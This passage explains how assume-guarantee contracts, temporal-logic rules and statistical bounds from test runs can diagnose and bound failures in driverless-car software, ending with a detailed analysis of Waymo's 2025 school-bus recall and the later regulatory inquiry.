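Graebener's *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation* (2024) uses assume-guarantee contracts to make this kind of diagnosis systematic. A contract is a pair (A, G), and a component satisfies it if it meets the guarantee G whenever its surroundings meet the assumption A. A component has therefore broken its contract only if A held and G failed.

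Suppose a car has these three contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | the pedestrian is in clear view | the reported position is within 0.5 m of the true one |
| Planner | perception reports every pedestrian | the planned path stays at least 1 m from the reported position |
| Tracking controller | the road is dry | the car stays within 0.3 m of the planned path |

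If all the assumptions and guarantees hold, the car stays at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 metres from the pedestrian. A collision while the assumptions hold therefore means that at least one guarantee has failed. Suppose the log shows a planned path 1.2 metres from the pedestrian's reported position and a car within 0.1 metres of that path. The planner and the tracking controller then met their guarantees, and the reported position must have been wrong by at least 1.1 metres. If the pedestrian was in clear view, perception broke its contract. If a van hid the pedestrian, no component broke its contract, and the engineers have to drop the assumption of a clear view or keep the car out of such situations.

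For systems with many components, Graebener uses Pacti to combine the contracts and builds a graph whose nodes are individual assumptions and guarantees. The engineer follows the graph back from the broken guarantee. Graebener's examples include two junctions with a driverless vehicle called Alice, one based on a failed attempt to cross a T-junction. These examples show how the method works, but not how often it would find the right component in a large system.

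The diagnosis is only as good as the contracts. In Apollo's most common failure, the planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. Each plan might satisfy a contract about distances, so the contract also needs a rule about changes of mind:

G (yielding → (yielding W crossing clear))

The operator W, "weak until", works like U but also allows the left side to hold forever. Narter and colleagues' extension of Pacti matters partly because temporal rules like this are needed.

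### What a series of passes proves

A failed run proves that the system can fail under the conditions of the test. Many passed runs can put an upper bound on how often failures occur, but a single passed run proves very little.

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of N runs without a violation is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

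(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of runs, so the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total. The 95% describes the test procedure, which would have less than a 5% chance of finding no violations if the true rate were above the bound.

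Testing for rare events on real roads requires an impractical amount of driving. If the benchmark is one death per 150 million kilometres, for example, a fleet would have to drive 450 million kilometres without a death to show that it does no worse. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues also put the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and note that a software change can require new evidence.

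The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose the pedestrian is on the crossing with probability q at each step, independently of earlier steps. The faulty controller collides only if the crossing is occupied at six particular steps, so the collision rate is q⁶. On a quiet street with q = 0.1, the rate is one in a million, and a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in three million runs. On a busy street with q = 0.8, the same software would collide in 26% of runs.

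Moving from a simulator to a real vehicle also changes the conditions. The modular program passed all eight simulated runs on the track with the obstacle on the bend. For N = 8, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate, yet the real car failed in half its runs. More simulations would have lowered the bound without making it more relevant to the real car, because repetition reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulator.

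Even the software under test may differ slightly from the deployed software. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported that neural networks can behave differently after engineers convert and compress them to run on a vehicle's computer.

Adversarial tests also break the assumptions that runs are independent and typical of traffic, because a falsification tool chooses each run based on earlier ones. If 1,500 such runs produce no violation, the tester cannot conclude that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

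A tester can correct for biased sampling if the tests come from a known distribution. Let r(x) be the probability density of test x in real traffic and s(x) its density in the test programme. The real failure rate is then approximately

(1/N) Σ r(x)/s(x), summed over the failed tests.

This method, importance sampling, can need far fewer runs than ordinary sampling when s favours dangerous situations. But it relies on an accurate r, and it misses any failure that s never produces. If no test fails, the estimated probability of failure is zero, but this does not prove that the system is safe.

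### Proof and coverage

A proof by model checking has no such sampling error, and it holds on both the quiet street and the busy one. But it covers only the runs that the model allows, and if the model omits the counter, the faulty controller can produce runs outside that set.

Engineers can use test runs to look for such departures from the model. If every run of the model is safe, any real violation must occur in a run that the model does not allow. N independent runs that all fit the model therefore limit the rate of violations to 3/N. This bound is no lower than before, but departures are easier to find than collisions. On the quiet street, the faulty controller advances without two clear looks in one run in 100,000, ten times as often as it collides.

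Coverage measures how much of a chosen list the tests have exercised. The list may contain lines of code, states of a model or types of traffic situation. Low coverage is a good reason to keep testing, because it shows which items no test has tried. High coverage does not measure how often the system fails, and its usefulness depends on what the list contains.

At the crossing, the tester could list every combination of positions that the vehicle and pedestrian can reach without a collision. If the pedestrian starts on the kerb, there are eight, and two runs of five steps cover them all:

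| Run | Pedestrian's moves | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| A | kerb, kerb, kerb, crossing, crossing | 0 |
| B | crossing, kerb, kerb, kerb, kerb | 0 |

Coverage is complete, but the counter always stays at zero. Line coverage would be better, since some test would have to reach the blind advance. Even then, the test with the alternating pedestrian would still pass, because the faulty line runs while the pedestrian is standing on the kerb.

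### Errors in the specification

All these results concern the formula the engineer wrote, which may not be the requirement the engineer had in mind. Fremont and colleagues, for instance, measure their 2.5-metre limit from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre and the sides are 0.95 metres from it. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre may be 0.3 metres from the bumper or 1.45 metres from a door, and the formula counts both as violations. Some of the track runs that it classed as unsafe were not even near-collisions.

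Missing rules are harder to notice because they produce no violations. Synthesis can reveal rules that contradict each other, since they make the specification unrealisable, but it gives no warning about a missing rule, because leaving out a rule makes the specification easier to satisfy.

A run can also satisfy a formula vacuously, meaning that part of the formula has no effect on the verdict, as when the condition of an "if … then" rule never arises. An engineer can check a model for this by using a model checker to try to prove that the condition never occurs. If the proof succeeds, the rule has not constrained the system. In a series of tests, the tester should count only the runs in which the condition arose. If three million drives include 200 encounters with a stopped school bus, all without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate for such encounters is 3/200, or 1.5%, rather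 than the one in a million obtained by counting every drive.

In a formula, "pedestrian on crossing" can mean that a pedestrian is there or that the vehicle has detected one. A controller can obey a rule about detected pedestrians and still hit a pedestrian it hasn't detected. To include this danger in a discrete model, the engineer needs separate propositions for the true and detected positions, and an assumption about how they can differ. If the sensor can miss an occupied crossing for even one step, the simple controller from the original example is no longer safe.

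### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall shows how these problems can combine. Two propositions describe most of the rule. Let a mean that a stopped school bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and let h mean that the car is stationary. An engineer might first write

G (a → F h)

which requires the car to stop at some point. A car that stops and then drives past the bus satisfies it. A better rule requires the car to stay put until the signals are off:

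G ((a ∧ h) → (h W ¬a))

But the earliest known event in NHTSA's recall filing would satisfy this rule vacuously. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. The car need never have been stationary for this to happen. Let s mean that the car is alongside the bus or has passed it. The specification also needs

G ((a ∧ ¬s) → (¬s W ¬a))

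so that a car that has not yet drawn level when the signals are on does not do so until they are off. This formula excludes cars that are already alongside when the signals start, which could not have complied.

The end of the waiting period also needs careful definition. The filing describes the fault as moving before the bus switched off its lights or withdrew its arm, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* summarises Texas law as requiring drivers to wait until the bus moves. Engineers working from these two descriptions would write different formulas and could reach different verdicts on the same run.

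According to the filing, the car moved off when its software determined that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle. After the update, avoiding this no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. In contract terms, the rule against impeding other vehicles seems to have relied on an unstated assumption about the prediction software, and the August release violated that assumption. The next table lists what each approach would have needed to expose the fault before deployment.

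| Approach | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Synthesis from a fault model | an engineer who suspected that a waiting car might move off to clear the way |
| Synthesis of obstacles and agents | a test objective that makes the car wait at an active bus, and a bus that keeps its signals on long enough |
| Model checking | a model that includes the rule against impeding others and allows the prediction to be wrong |
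| Falsification or trained agents | simulated traffic that triggers the same prediction, and runs that continue after the car has yielded |

Falsification seems the most practical of these, because it runs the actual release, including the interaction between prediction and the older rule. Waymo's engineers could also compare the old and new releases on the same bus encounters, much as Lee and colleagues compared two collision-avoidance systems. Distance-based robustness would help little while the car waits. But the fault was common enough to produce 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, so a varied set of encounters might have exposed it.

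Model checking could have revealed the conflict before the August release, because a model that allowed any prediction would include a run in which the car stops, determines that it is in the way and drives on. The engineers might have dismissed this run as a false alarm, since the old prediction software did not produce this behaviour. Calculating the hardest move or editing recorded traffic would be less suitable, because both methods focus on vehicle positions, while this fault depended on signals and how the car interpreted them.

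Waymo installed the update in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 1 December, another Waymo car passed a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to the Austin school district's police chief (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

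Those tests could not have established a low failure rate, whatever their results. If each car had met a bus every two minutes without an error, the 240 encounters would have put an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate, and only for conditions like those in the car park. The tests would also have missed the cause of the violation on 12 January 2026 unless the tester let the remote assistant give wrong answers. After the assistant answered "No", the tester could have detected the violation with a formula about the bus's actual signals, but not with one about what the car believed.

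In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The inquiry will examine the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the fault the recall addressed.

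Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a person or a camera on the bus to record the violation. To bound the violation rate, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since then and how many of those encounters anyone had checked.
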